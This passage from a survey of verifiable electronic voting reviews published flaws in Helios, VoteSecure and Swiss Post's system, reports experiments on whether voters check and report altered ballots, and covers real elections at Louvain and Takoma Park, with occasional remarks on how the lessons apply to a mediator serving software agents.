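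The server can fix this by rejecting any ballot that contains an encrypted vote already on the list. It must also accept only one way of writing each number. In the small example, exponents repeat after eleven, so a response of 6 could also be written as 17, and a copy changed in this way would look new.

Cortier and Smyth considered putting the voter's identity into the hash instead, so that Alice's proof would fail if submitted under Mallory's name. They decided against it because the device would then know who was voting when it encrypted the ballot, and could cheat the voters least likely to test it. A mediator could use this repair, since a software agent that encrypts its own report has no reason to hide its name from the encryption program.

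### What the hash left out

Rejecting copied ballots works only if nobody can disguise a copy. Anyone can re-encrypt a ballot to make it look different, but the original proof should then fail. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012) found in *How Not to Prove Yourself* that a dishonest voter in Helios could adjust the proof to fit the disguised ballot. Earlier analyses of Helios had assumed stronger proofs than the software produced.

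The cause was the incomplete hash mentioned earlier. It covered the prover's commitments but not the statement, which is the encrypted vote and the other numbers the proof was about. A prover who learns the challenge before the whole statement is fixed can choose the rest of it to satisfy the verifier's equations, even if the resulting statement is false.

The most serious failure was in verifiability. Corrupt trustees working with one voter could have posted a ballot that held, for example, 50 or minus 50 votes for a candidate, along with a valid-looking proof that it held 0 or 1. No observer could have distinguished it from an ordinary ballot. A single trustee could also have ruined the decryption while appearing honest, leaving the election without a result and no way to identify who was responsible.

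The trustees had to choose the election's key to fit the forged proof, so they could probably forge only one encrypted vote per election. In approval voting, where voters can choose any number of candidates, one is enough to change the result. Where voters could choose only a few candidates, the separate proof about each question's total limited the damage, and Bernhard and colleagues concluded that such cheating could not have changed the result of the Belgian university's presidential election. They also described a more demanding attack, in which trustees who had obtained every voter's random numbers could announce any result with the help of one accomplice.

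Adding the statement to the hash fixes all this and takes almost no extra computing time. Bernhard and colleagues proved that with this change and a check for repeated encrypted votes, votes stay secret as long as at least one trustee is honest. But in *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again*, Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2020) found a related gap in Belenios, a system built on Helios that did not have the original fault. An attacker who controlled its server and trustees could fake a proof in certain circumstances.

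### Two voters, one ballot

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt coined the term "clash attack" in 2012 for a fraud in which several voters unknowingly check the same ballot. They described such attacks on ThreeBallot, a system called Wombat and a variant of Helios. The fraud works like the shared pseudonyms described earlier, and encryption does not prevent it. A corrupt machine can give two of Ann's supporters the tracking number of the same encrypted ballot, then post a ballot for Ben in place of the second supporter's. Opening the shared ballot would not expose the fraud, because it contains a vote for Ann.

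The attack works only if the voter can't tell whether anything in the ballot is unique to her. Listing ballots under voters' real names prevents it, because the two voters would check different entries. Removing the names improves secrecy but makes the attack possible again. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials* (2025) discusses this for systems in which the voter checks her ballot on a second device. The device fetches an encrypted ballot from the system and shows her the choice inside, but if the ballot has no name on it, it could be another voter's ballot with the same choice. The designer therefore has to add something unique that the voter can recognise, such as a number she picked herself. Agents using a mediator seldom need to hide that they took part, so the mediator could list their encrypted reports by name.

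A recent case is VoteSecure, an open-source protocol and software kit for voting by phone. Its developer, Free & Fair, released it in November 2025 as a secure core for other companies to build into complete voting systems. Its sponsor, the Mobile Voting Foundation, claimed that secure and verifiable mobile voting was now within reach. A month later, *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, disputed that claim.

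On 13 January 2026, Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira reported clash attacks on VoteSecure's process for casting and checking ballots. According to Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a statement by 21 computer scientists, the flaw lets attackers steal votes. The statement also describes a separate problem with receipts, which arises because VoteSecure lets a voter check a ballot on another device and then cast that same ballot. If that device is her own computer, she can install software that saves the ballot's random numbers during the check, then use them to prove her vote to a buyer. To prevent this, Helios makes voters discard any ballot they test.

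Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free & Fair had told earlier critics that they disagreed mainly about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised. Kiniry and Zimmerman later wrote in *An open engine for checking ballots* that independent researchers had found three issues in the first releases of VoteSecure. Versions 1.1 and 1.1.1 corrected them with a minor change to the protocol and some additional checks. Their account does not name the issues, so it is unclear whether the clash attack was one of them. They add that nobody has used VoteSecure in a public election, so the review came at the right time.

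### A valid shuffle proof for altered votes

In 2018, Swiss Post proposed sVote 2.1, a voting system developed by the company Scytl, for use by up to 100 percent of voters in participating cantons. Four servers shuffled the ballots in turn, and each had to prove that it had not changed any. In *How not to prove your election outcome* (2020), Haines, Lewis and colleagues showed that a dishonest server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

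The shuffle proof relied on commitments like those described earlier for everlasting privacy, which bind the server only if nobody knows the exponent that connects their base numbers. In sVote, each server generated its own base numbers by raising a public number to random exponents it had picked. The server therefore had the exponents that nobody should know, and security depended on the program erasing them, which no auditor could check.

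A server that can open its commitments to different values can change its answers after it receives the random challenges, and so get a false list through verification. Haines and colleagues found two ways to exploit this. The first required the random numbers used to encrypt the votes being changed, which malware on voters' computers could supply. The second did not require those numbers, but it needed rigged election parameters and worked only for certain candidates. The fraud left no trace in the existing proofs, so auditing them more carefully would not have exposed it.

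The servers can fix the flaw by deriving the base numbers from a public starting value with a hash, so that nobody learns the exponents. Everyone who checks the election must repeat this derivation. Haines and colleagues found the same flaw in other shuffling software, including research prototypes whose developers understood the danger but whose users might not.

Scytl had a security proof for sVote, and Haines and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffle proofs were sound. The document containing the security proof also described a correct way to prove decryption, but the specification and the code used a different one with an incomplete hash. Bernhard and colleagues had warned against incomplete hashes seven years earlier. A server that exploited this flaw could have turned selected votes into nonsense. The invalid votes would have looked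 suspicious, but the formal verification would have passed.

Another flaw would have remained even if every proof had been sound. Voters received a code for each of their answers and compared it with a printed sheet. The system represented each answer by a prime number and the whole ballot by the product of those primes. The voter's device proved that the codes together matched this product, but not that each code matched its own answer. Different factors can give the same product. For example, 35 is 5 × 7, but also 3 × 35/3. A cheating device might therefore have changed the answer to an important question and still obtained the code the voter expected, though the code for a minor question would have been invalid. Haines and colleagues were unsure whether this would work in practice, and recommended a separate proof for each answer.

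These flaws became public because Swiss law requires that anyone can obtain the source code of systems used at this scale free of charge, examine it and publish the findings. Swiss Post at first asked reviewers to sign an agreement that restricted when they could publish, but copies of the code circulated online, and Haines and colleagues worked from those. After they reported the problems, no version of sVote was used in the May 2019 referendum or that October's federal elections. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* quotes a Federal Chancellery spokesman who confirmed that Swiss Post had not met the legal requirements.

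Publication also helped people outside Switzerland. Scytl's code for a state election in New South Wales, Australia, contained one of the same flaws, which the Swiss findings exposed while voting there was under way. Secret audits would be a poor substitute for publication. Scytl later said its code already included a proper method for generating the base numbers, but as far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official audits noticed that the program did not use it.

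### What a break-in test leaves out

Swiss Post bought the rights to the system in 2020 and has since changed it substantially. In July 2026, it invited hackers to attack an exact copy for just under three weeks. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026), the hackers submitted 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six, rating one as high severity, one as medium and four as low. The most serious flaw could have made the voting server unavailable but, according to Swiss Post, did not endanger the votes. The hackers received about 38,000 Swiss francs in total.

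The test is good evidence about attacks from outside, since many people tried to break in and they found a fault that could have interrupted a real election. But verifiability is also supposed to protect voters against the people who run the system, including Swiss Post. In 2019, the danger came from whoever controlled a shuffling server, and a hacker attacking the voting website would not have controlled one. The number of visitors is also weak evidence of how many studied the mathematics. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) lists 26 reports from the previous year's test, none of which concerned the cryptography or the source code.

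In addition to this test, Swiss Post (2024) invites experts to search its documents and code for errors and to run the system on their own computers, where they can reach parts that a website visitor cannot. Those methods have produced more worrying results.

*Vestigial Vulnerabilities in Deployed Verifiable E-Voting Systems* (Haines and Rose, 2025) describes ten weaknesses in Swiss Post's system and Belenios. In a later talk, *Verified but Not Secure* (2026), Haines and Rose count six as exploitable and place all ten outside the audited cryptographic core. They estimate that the eight weaknesses in Swiss Post's system would have earned between €360,000 and €1 million under its reward scheme, many times what the 2026 test paid out.

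One of these weaknesses involved an election with two ballot boxes. Some programs identified a file of votes by a label inside it, while the program that produced the final count used the file's name. An attacker who controlled the files could mismatch the labels and names, and the system would announce each box's votes as the other's, even though every proof about the shuffling would still pass. In another case, the servers could process more ballot boxes than the auditors knew about. The auditors would check all the boxes they had been told to expect, and the votes in the others would disappear.

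The formal proofs missed these problems because they modelled a simpler system. In the proof that outsiders can check the count, the auditor is an eight-line process, but the real auditing program has to unpack files, match their names and handle several ballot boxes at once. Haines and Rose suggest that reviewers list every input a corrupt participant could send to each part of the system. They also suggest that each honest part compare new data with what it has already seen, but they don't claim that these steps would close the gap between the model and the real system.

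### Why the same mistakes return

Several of these failures involved a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Swiss voting device proved a statement about the product of the codes, but voters cared about each code. The Swiss auditors could verify a complete set of ballot boxes that was not the real set. A mediator could make the same mistake by proving that its recommendations follow from *some* valid list of reports. The proof has to identify the list that the agents checked, the announced rule and the round of mediation.

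Other failures occurred because the party being checked chose a value that should have been outside its control. The Swiss servers chose their own base numbers, and the Helios trustees could choose the election's key to fit a forged proof. For a mediator, the obvious danger is the random draw. In the dare-or-yield game, a mediator that favours the first player could choose the supposedly random number to suit that player, then correctly prove that its recommendation followed from that number.

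A checking program can also inherit faults from the system it checks. Cortier and Kremer point out that a test is useless if malicious software runs it, and recommend repeating it on different machines with software from different parties. This would expose a corrupt program but not a mistake in a specification that all the programs share. An independent checker written from the Helios documents would have reproduced the incomplete hash and accepted the forged ballot. Reviewers therefore also need to examine the rules for checking and ask what a passing result implies.

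No number of reviews can show that a system has no flaws left. Haines and colleagues looked at only a small part of the 2019 code and warned that correcting the known errors might not make it secure. Before the new Swiss system's planned introduction in 2022, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry found that dishonest authorities could learn the votes of several people they chose without detection (*A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*). In 2024, Haines was still reporting new violations of secrecy and integrity, including one that had been in the system for several years (*Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3*).

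Reviewers also have trouble keeping up with changes to the code. In *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2*, Haines and Pereira (2026) said that the code continued to improve, but they did not check all of the latest changes, which exceeded 100,000 lines. They found another weakness in the voters' own checks, though officials would detect it during the count. A mediator built on frequently updated software would have the same problem, because a review covers only the version the reviewers saw.

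A repaired flaw may come back. Before 2023, parts of the Swiss system accepted setup commands during voting. Swiss Post blocked the commands that reviewers had identified, but then added a new service without the same restriction. Haines and Rose found that an attacker could use this service to start the count early and learn how people had voted.

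## What experiments show about people checking their votes

Most of the systems described so far leave the cast-as-intended check to the voter, and no proof or code review can show whether she will do it. She has to cast a valid ballot, complete the check and, if something is wrong, notice and report it. Most experiments have tested only part of this sequence, and people who manage one step often fail at the next.

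### Casting a vote

Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014), in *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems*, had 37 people vote with Helios, Scantegrity II and Prêt à Voter. Prêt à Voter is a paper system in which the voter marks a randomly ordered list of candidates and then tears off the names. The participants managed to cast only 58% of their ballots.

In *From Error to Error*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues reexamined the data to find out why. With Helios, the most common failure was to encrypt a ballot and never log in to cast it. Helios puts the login late as a precaution against dishonest software, and some people lost their votes because of it. With the two paper systems, the most common failure was not scanning the finished ballot. *How Hard Can It Be to Place a Ballot*, a follow-up on ballot boxes, notes that users often ignored or bypassed a scanner that stood apart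 from the box.

Acemyan and colleagues thought designers could probably remove these errors, and some evidence supports this. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) cites a 93% success rate for STAR-Vote, a verifiable system in which a machine at the polling station marks a paper ballot.

### Completing the check

In the 2014 experiment, 53% of participants failed to verify their votes, most commonly because they had never cast a ballot. Assuming only people who had cast a ballot could verify it, about four in five of them succeeded (47% of all participants, out of the 58% who cast a ballot). Results were worse for the Benaloh challenge in Helios. *What Did I Really Vote For?* (Marky, Kulyk and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43% of participants completed it and that it scored 20 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. In another Helios study, two of 20 people succeeded.

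Marky and colleagues then tested whether a better design would help. They ran a mock parliamentary election with 95 first-time voters in Germany, whose average age was 18.5, and gave each a card that told them which party to choose and to check their vote. Each participant used one of three methods. In the manual method, as in Helios, they wrote down a 43-character code, copied the data that opens the ballot into another website and compared the code it displayed with their own. In the automatic method, the voting page sent the data for them, but they still compared the codes. In the mobile method, a phone scanned the data and compared the codes for them.

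| Method | Completed the check | Average time | Failed but believed they had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 19 of 31 | 131 seconds | 8 |
| Automatic | 26 of 32 | 47 seconds | 4 |
| Mobile | 26 of 32 | 61 seconds | 3 |

The differences in time were statistically significant, but those in completion were not. Of the 24 people who failed, 15 thought they had verified their votes (last column), which is the most worrying result because in a real election they would have had no reason to try again. Marky and colleagues recommend using the phone, which can expose cheating even by an infected computer, and the automatic method for people without one. However, scanning was unreliable, and a single code took from 2 to 150 seconds to scan.

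Many participants were also confused that they couldn't cast the ballot they had just checked, and it seemed backwards to them that the vote that counted went in unchecked. People usually check the thing they are about to use, such as the address on a letter before they post it. The Benaloh challenge is more like striking a few matches to find out whether the box is dry, since each match that lights is used up. The voter has to discard a checked ballot because she could otherwise use it to sell her vote. *Verifiability in Electronic Voting*, Gharadaghy and Volkamer's guide for people without security training, points out that she also has to come back later to confirm that the ballot she cast reached the public list, so verifying her vote takes two extra steps.

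Marky and colleagues suggest either explaining this better or letting people check the vote they actually cast. VoteSecure let voters check their cast vote, but they could turn the check into a receipt. The Swiss system also lets voters check the vote they cast, using printed codes sent by post. Merino and colleagues describe a study in which 18 people tried three kinds of voting codes and rated the version with QR codes well for clarity and efficiency. These ratings don't show whether voters would notice a wrong code, which the Swiss checks depend on.

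### Noticing an altered vote

Marky and colleagues never altered a vote, so every completed check in their study passed. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that altered every participant's vote. A ballot-marking device is a touch-screen machine that prints a paper ballot for the voter to read and put into a scanner. Voters check the ballot by reading names, without any cryptography, so it should be about as easy as a check can be.

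Bernhard and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with real voting machines and 13 contests from the city's latest midterm ballot. They told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new kind of machine. On every printout, one contest differed from what the voter had chosen. An observer recorded who looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and staff recorded who complained.

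| Condition | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Told, after printing, that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked, after printing, whether they had reviewed it | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, then told about the record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
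| List of candidates to vote for, then asked about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign had no effect, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to it did not see it. Telling people about the official record made nearly all of them look, but most still missed the error. Only the last condition raised the reporting rate by a statistically significant amount. That result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers drew up the lists at random and participants had to search for unfamiliar names. Voters who already know whom they support may read less carefully.

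People can find such errors when they have to. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum (2022) required participants to check altered ballots against a list, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) conclude in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't. Those who do look may only glance. In one real polling place, they spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests, according to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*.

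Noticing an error does not always lead to an accusation either. Of the 44 people in Ann Arbor who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey, five thought they might have caused it themselves. Three participants said they would not know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election. One participant answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right," when asked about reviewing the paper.

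### From complaints to security

The testing rate in the detection formula for Helios should be the share of voters who check, notice and report. Without any intervention, 36 of the 91 people in Ann Arbor looked at their printouts, seven described the change correctly in the survey and six told a poll worker. If each group was part of the one before it, the rate is

36/91 × 7/36 × 6/7 = 0.40 × 0.19 × 0.86 = 0.066.

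If a machine alters 50 ballots and each affected voter has a 6.6% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports any of them is (1 − 0.066)<sup>50</sup>, or about 3%. Assuming instead that everyone who looked at their ballot would report a change raises the rate to 40% and lowers that chance to less than one in 100 billion. The 6.6% rate is uncertain because it is based on only six reports, and a standard calculation puts it anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

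Even a 97% chance of at least one report is less comforting than it sounds. Bernhard and colleagues point out that there is no practical way to prove that the machine misbehaved, since the voter may be mistaken or lying. Officials therefore have to wait for many complaints. If *d* is the share of altered ballots that voters report and correct, and *m* is the winning margin as a share of all votes, the smallest fraud that changes the result produces complaints from this share of voters:

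*m* × *d* / (2 × (1 − *d*)).

Suppose 100,000 people vote and the margin is 0.5%, or 500 votes. The machine has to switch 250 votes successfully. Because voters correct 6.6% of its alterations, it must attempt about 268. That leads to about 18 complaints, and if there are 100 polling places, most will receive none. For 0.1% of voters to complain, which might justify an investigation, voters would have to correct about 29% of the alterations. For 1% to complain, which might justify a new election, they would have to correct 80%.

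The model assumes that the machine picks its victims at random, but a clever attacker would be selective. Malicious software could target voters who leave contests blank, since they may be less careful, or voters who use large text because they see poorly.

In end-to-end verifiable systems, complaints from the same 18 people can be more convincing if they come with evidence. In Scantegrity II, an invented code is valid less than 1% of the time in a five-candidate race, so 18 complaints with valid codes would be very hard to dismiss. Such evidence is even more important for a mediator with two agents, because it may only ever receive one complaint.

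### Real and fake credentials from a booth

A coerced voter can hand over a fake credential, which looks real but casts votes that don't count. However, the authority could keep her real credential and give her only fakes, so she needs to know which kind she has without being able to prove it to anyone else.

*TRIP* (2022) describes a registration procedure meant to achieve this, part of a voting system called Votegral. The voter shows her identity papers to an official, receives a ticket and enters a booth with a kiosk, a pile of envelopes and a pen. To get her real credential, she goes through four steps:

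1. She scans her ticket.
2. The kiosk prints a code and a symbol on a strip of paper.
3. She picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans the code on it.
4. The kiosk prints two more codes on the strip.

For a fake credential, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole strip at once.

The order matters for the same reason it does in the proof Helios trustees give when they decrypt a total. For the real credential, the kiosk has to commit before it reads the random challenge on the envelope. When it makes a fake one, it already has the challenge, so it can work backwards to a proof that looks valid but proves nothing. The strips all pass the same mathematical test, so a coercer can't tell them apart. The voter can, because she saw the order in which the kiosk printed them, and she marks the envelopes with the pen to remember.

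On the way out, the voter shows an official any one of her credentials, and at home she activates the real one on a device she trusts. Voters who couldn't hide a real credential until then can instead cast a standing vote in the booth, for example by delegating their vote to a political party, and leave with only fake credentials. *TRIP* also reports a portable kiosk that can register people for 11 hours on a battery pack.

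Merino and colleagues tried the procedure on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston, including a control group of 30 who saw only real credentials. Of all 150, 95% created their credentials without help, and 87% also activated them unaided. Some then voted with the wrong credential, which lowered the overall success rate to 83%. Merino and colleagues compare this with 60% for Helios and Prêt à Voter and 50% for Scantegrity II in the 2014 experiment, though the tasks differed too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

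Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 92 made at least one. When the staff told them to vote with their real credential, 83 did. Of the other nine, one had thrown the real credential away by mistake, and eight used a fake even though they had marked their envelopes clearly. Yet 91 of the 92 had just given the right answer, on their first try, to a quiz question about how to tell the credentials apart. Merino and colleagues could not find the cause. They mention that people may have forgotten which credential was real, misread the instructions, or deliberately used a fake because they treated the staff member as a coercer.

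These errors are serious because the system can't warn voters when it discards a fake vote. In the survey, 53% said they would create fake credentials in real life. If the same share of all voters did so and a tenth of them made this mistake, about 5% of voters would lose their votes, which is more than the margin in many elections. Whether that risk is justified depends on how common coercion is. Of the 150 participants, 26% said that they or someone they knew had experienced it, and they named family members most often. But several people can know the same victim, so the share of voters under pressure could be much smaller.

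Sixty participants used a dishonest kiosk, which asked for the envelope before printing anything and so gave them a fake credential instead of their real one. Half had watched a video that taught only the correct procedure, and 3 of those 30 reported the kiosk to the staff. The other half had watched a version that also showed how to recognise a hacked kiosk, and 14 of those 30 reported it. If the kiosk stole ten credentials, the chance that nobody would report it is about 35% at the first group's reporting rate and 0.2% at the second group's.

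No user of an honest kiosk complained to the staff, so an on-the-spot complaint was a reliable sign of a problem in this experiment. In the exit survey, where mentioning a problem was easy, about 8% of these users said something had seemed odd, mostly because the process had confused them. The warning may have reduced trust a little, as the median rating fell from "highly" to "somewhat" trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, 16 of the 30 people who had seen the warning said nothing to the staff minutes later, and 13 did not mention the trick in the survey.

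A software agent would notice messages sent in the wrong order, because it can record the order and compare it with the rule every time. A mediator could use this method to convince an agent that a recommendation is genuine. The agent could have forged the transcript it is left with, so the transcript would prove nothing to a competitor.

### Instructions, stakes and time

Mock elections can overstate or understate how often real voters would check their votes. Marky and colleagues told people to check, so their completion rates measure whether people can do it and probably overstate how many would. The library election had no consequences, which may have made people more careless than usual, though some took it seriously enough to refuse to vote for the candidates on their list. Participants who had voted in the original midterm election detected the errors 20% of the time, compared with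 3% for everyone else. This suggests that people check more when they care about the result, but the groups were too unequal for Bernhard and colleagues to establish this statistically.

The samples were also unusual. Ann Arbor is among the most educated cities in the United States, the German participants were mostly pupils and students, and a few people in Boston declined to take part because they opposed online voting. The Boston voters used their credentials within minutes, whereas people using TRIP would need to remember for years which credential is real.

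The Boston study can't show whether a frightened person would manage to lie about a fake credential, because no experimenter threatened anyone. None of these experiments tested what officials do when complaints arrive. Officials at a polling station could receive 18 accurate reports and treat every one as a voter's mistake.

### A check without software

Designers can simplify checks that are too hard to understand. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* quotes a 2026 study by Julie Haney and colleagues in which American election experts worried that verifiable systems would look like a "black box" and that telling voters to trust the mathematics would not be acceptable. These are experts' predictions about voters, which are weaker evidence than observations of how voters behave.

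*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, from March 2026, proposes a polling-station scheme that people can verify with addition and subtraction. A transparent lottery machine in the booth draws balls that give the voter a number. Suppose she chooses a candidate named Ann on a touch screen. The voting machine marks a paper ballot, which she puts into a sealed box, and prints a receipt with a row for each candidate. Her own number appears beside Ann, and beside each other candidate is the number of an earlier voter who chose that candidate. She checks that the number beside Ann matches the balls, which are still visible.

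After the election, officials publish every number with its vote, grouped into lists of about 5,000 that one person can count by hand. The voter looks for her number under Ann's name. Somebody else who reads the receipt finds a genuine vote for every candidate and can't tell which is hers. (Officials cast one vote for each candidate before the polls open, to give the first voters something to hide among, and subtract these votes at the end.)

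The lottery machine guards against the old trick of giving two like-minded voters the same pseudonym, but even a rigged machine would not help an attacker much. With ten million voters and twelve-digit pseudonyms, about 50 pairs of voters would share one by chance. An attacker who predicted votes correctly nine times in ten could steal about 180 votes before causing 20 extra visible duplicates. Stealing hundreds of thousands of votes would cause tens of thousands of extra duplicates.

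The drawback is weaker protection against coercion. Because voters see the number before they choose, a coercer can order a voter to choose Ann if the number is even and Ben if it is odd. If she votes for a third candidate, about a quarter of the time her receipt will show an odd number beside Ann and an even one beside Ben, which tells him that she disobeyed. Someone with inside data from the election authority, or with a very large collection of receipts, could also work out individual votes. But a relative who only demands to see the receipt learns nothing from it, and people in Boston mentioned pressure from relatives most often.

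The paper uses a calculation to argue that a few careful checkers would be enough to expose an attack. In an election with ten million votes, Ann beats Ben by 51% to 49%, and an attacker reverses those percentages by switching 200,000 of her votes. Suppose the attacker knows 100,000 Ann voters who will never check. It must choose the other 100,000 at random from her remaining five million, so each careful checker among them has a 2% chance of finding her vote changed. With 1,000 such checkers, the expected number of discoveries is 20, and the chance of at least ten is about 99.5%. But just over 100,000 switches would be enough to make Ben the winner, and the attacker could take nearly all of those from the voters who never check.

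The calculation also assumes that every checker whose vote has changed notices and reports the change. In Ann Arbor, only one in six of those who looked at their printouts did so. At that rate, the expected number of complaints would be about three, and the chance of at least ten would be roughly 0.2%. People who print a list and search it for their number would surely do better than those who glance at a sheet of paper, and Kortum's results suggest that they might miss almost nothing.

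*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* postulates that a simple check will attract far more voters than a cryptographic one, but it doesn't test this. The Ann Arbor voters had an even simpler check, since the paper was already in their hands, and 60% of them did not look at it. The scheme therefore also requires officials to count a random sample of the paper ballots by hand, whether or not voters check theirs. A mediator that receives its reports electronically would have no second record to audit unless its agents kept one.

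## What happened in real elections

In a real election, voters have something at stake and no experimenter tells them to check anything. Two elections in 2009 produced unusually detailed figures on what voters do. A Belgian university chose its president using Helios, and the city of Takoma Park, Maryland, chose its mayor and council using Scantegrity II. Estonia and Switzerland have since added years of experience with internet voting. In two recent votes, one in a society of cryptographers and one in a Swiss canton, officials could not open the electronic ballot box.

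### Louvain, 2009

The Université catholique de Louvain let all its staff and students, about 25,000 people, elect its president. Around 5,000 registered, and almost 4,000 voted in each of two rounds. Adida and colleagues, who ran the election, knew of no earlier one of this kind with thousands of voters and a significant outcome.

Besides adopting a new counting method and a shared key, the Louvain team changed how Helios handled complaints. In the first version, anyone could claim without evidence that a ballot was missing, and voters whose ballots really were missing had no way to prove it. At Louvain, the server gave each voter a digitally signed document when she registered and another, containing the hash of her ballot, when voting closed. If her ballot later changed, she could show the signed document to the election commission. The commission could ask anyone who complained without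 a signed document why she didn't have one.

The university also made people register before they could vote, because many eligible voters were unlikely to take part and an insider could have cast ballots in their names. The by-laws kept even the fact of voting confidential, so each registrant got an alias made up of "ER" and six digits. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the commission to confirm that the aliases belonged to real people.

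The trustees included students and administrative staff, most of whom could not judge whether to trust the program that generated their keys. Computer scientists brought laptops to a meeting, took out the hard disks and disabled the wireless cards. They started the machines from CDs, saved the keys on USB sticks and then destroyed the CDs. No single person could easily have stolen the keys, but the trustees still had to trust the experts in the room. Adida and colleagues found this problem harder to solve than checking the count. Anyone can repeat a check of the count, but trustees have to generate their keys safely the first time.

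The weighting of votes caused a subtler problem. The by-laws forbade revealing how each group had voted. Nobody decrypted the groups' subtotals, but an exact weighted total can reveal them. Suppose a student's vote counts 1 and a professor's counts 1,000. A total of 3,012 then means that three professors and twelve students chose the candidate. If a professor's vote counts only 5, a total of 27 could come, for example, from three professors and twelve students or from four professors and seven students. The official weights at Louvain were so large and precise that each total would almost certainly have had only one possible breakdown. The organisers replaced them with coarser weights that left about 100,000 possible breakdowns for each candidate and changed the totals by less than 0.0001.

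That precision was necessary because the leading candidate got 555.44 of 1,111 weighted votes in the first round, 0.06 short of half. The university had to hold a second round, which he won clearly. A mediator that recommends a very exact price could reveal its clients' costs in the same way, however good its encryption is.

After voting closed, the organisers froze the bulletin board and set aside a full day for voters to look up their ballots, which about 30% did. Over the two rounds, seven people complained. Some had not voted and were trying to do so late, some were curious about the system, and others had mixed up their receipts. To complain, a voter had to make a new ballot, print and sign a receipt for it, and fax or carry it to the commission. The organisers deliberately made this laborious to stop people treating the audit day as extra voting time. An independent company wrote its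 own program to check the count and confirmed the result.

Adida and colleagues had expected complaints to be a burden, but concluded that complaints are easier to handle when both sides can show evidence. Seven unfounded complaints are weak evidence for this. The commission learned that it could dismiss a baseless complaint, but it never had to decide what to do about a valid one. The 30% figure covers only the check that a vote was recorded as cast. Adida and colleagues give no figure for how many voters tested whether their browser had encrypted the right choice.

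### Takoma Park, 2009

Carback and colleagues describe Takoma Park's November 2009 election as the first binding government election to use an end-to-end verifiable system with a secret ballot. About 16% of the 10,934 registered voters voted. They report 1,722 voters in their summary and 1,728 votes in their results.

Voters could ignore the hidden codes under the ovals, and most did. The website recorded checks of 81 ballots. About 66 of these, just under 4% of the votes, were checked before the deadline for complaints. A few more people checked their ballots on the outside auditors' websites.

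One voter complained that the website showed an 8 where he had written down a 0, and he asked for clearer printing next time. He added that a less trusting person would have taken the mismatch as proof of a changed vote. When the trustees opened the commitments, the auditors' programs found nothing wrong, so he had probably misread the digit. Under Scantegrity's dispute test, an honest mistake like his can look like a false accusation.

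The city also used checks that did not depend on voters. Lillie Coney of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, picked about 50 ballots at random during the day and marked every oval. All the codes on them later matched the published ones. Ben Adida and the cryptographer Filip Zagórski each wrote software to check the count, and both confirmed it. City staff and the Scantegrity team also counted all the paper ballots by hand. The hand totals differed slightly from the electronic ones, partly because some people had written in a name without filling in the oval beside it.

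Of these audits, only the hand count finished before the city certified the result, two days after the election. Voters could still complain until the following evening, and Adida and Zagórski reported three days after that. Officials had therefore declared the winners before the cryptographic evidence was complete. Similarly, a mediator's clients may often have to act on a recommendation before anyone has finished checking it.

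Carback and colleagues state that 66 checks were enough to expose, with high probability, any fraud large enough to change the outcome. This is well supported for the mayor's race, which the winner led by 1,000 votes to 664. An attacker would have had to switch 169 votes to reverse that result, and the chance that none of 66 random checkers held an altered ballot is about 0.1%. The claim is weaker for the Ward 6 council race, where one candidate beat the other by 138 to 61 and switching 39 votes would have reversed the result. If people in every ward checked at the same rate, only seven or eight did so in Ward 6, and all of them would have missed the fraud about one time in five, though the hand count made up for this weakness.

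In an exit survey of 271 voters, about three quarters of those who answered gave the system one of the top two ratings out of seven for ease of use and for their confidence in it. About 70% did so when asked whether the option to check online increased their confidence. Roughly one in ten gave the lowest rating on each question. Many of the confident voters had only a vague idea of how the checks worked, and quite a few had not realised that they could check, despite posters, a newsletter and instructions on the ballot. Some said they had skipped the instructions because they knew how to vote. Five of the twelve poll workers returned a questionnaire, and one wondered whether Scantegrity was worth the extra trouble.

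### How much a quiet election proves

Neither election produced a well-founded complaint, but the lack of one is much stronger evidence at Louvain than in Takoma Park. Suppose somebody had replaced 20 randomly chosen ballots in each election after the voters cast them.

| | Louvain | Takoma Park |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Almost 4,000 in each round | 1,728 |
| Voters who checked | About 30% | Just under 4% |
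| Complaints | 7 over two rounds, all unfounded | 1, probably a misread digit |
| Chance that no checker had a replaced ballot | 0.08% | 46% |

So a small fraud in Takoma Park would still have had nearly an even chance of drawing no complaint. These figures assume that everyone who checks a replaced ballot notices the change, which the laboratory results give reason to doubt. They also cover only what happens after a ballot is cast. At Louvain, for example, a virus that changed votes in the browser would have left every tracking number correct.

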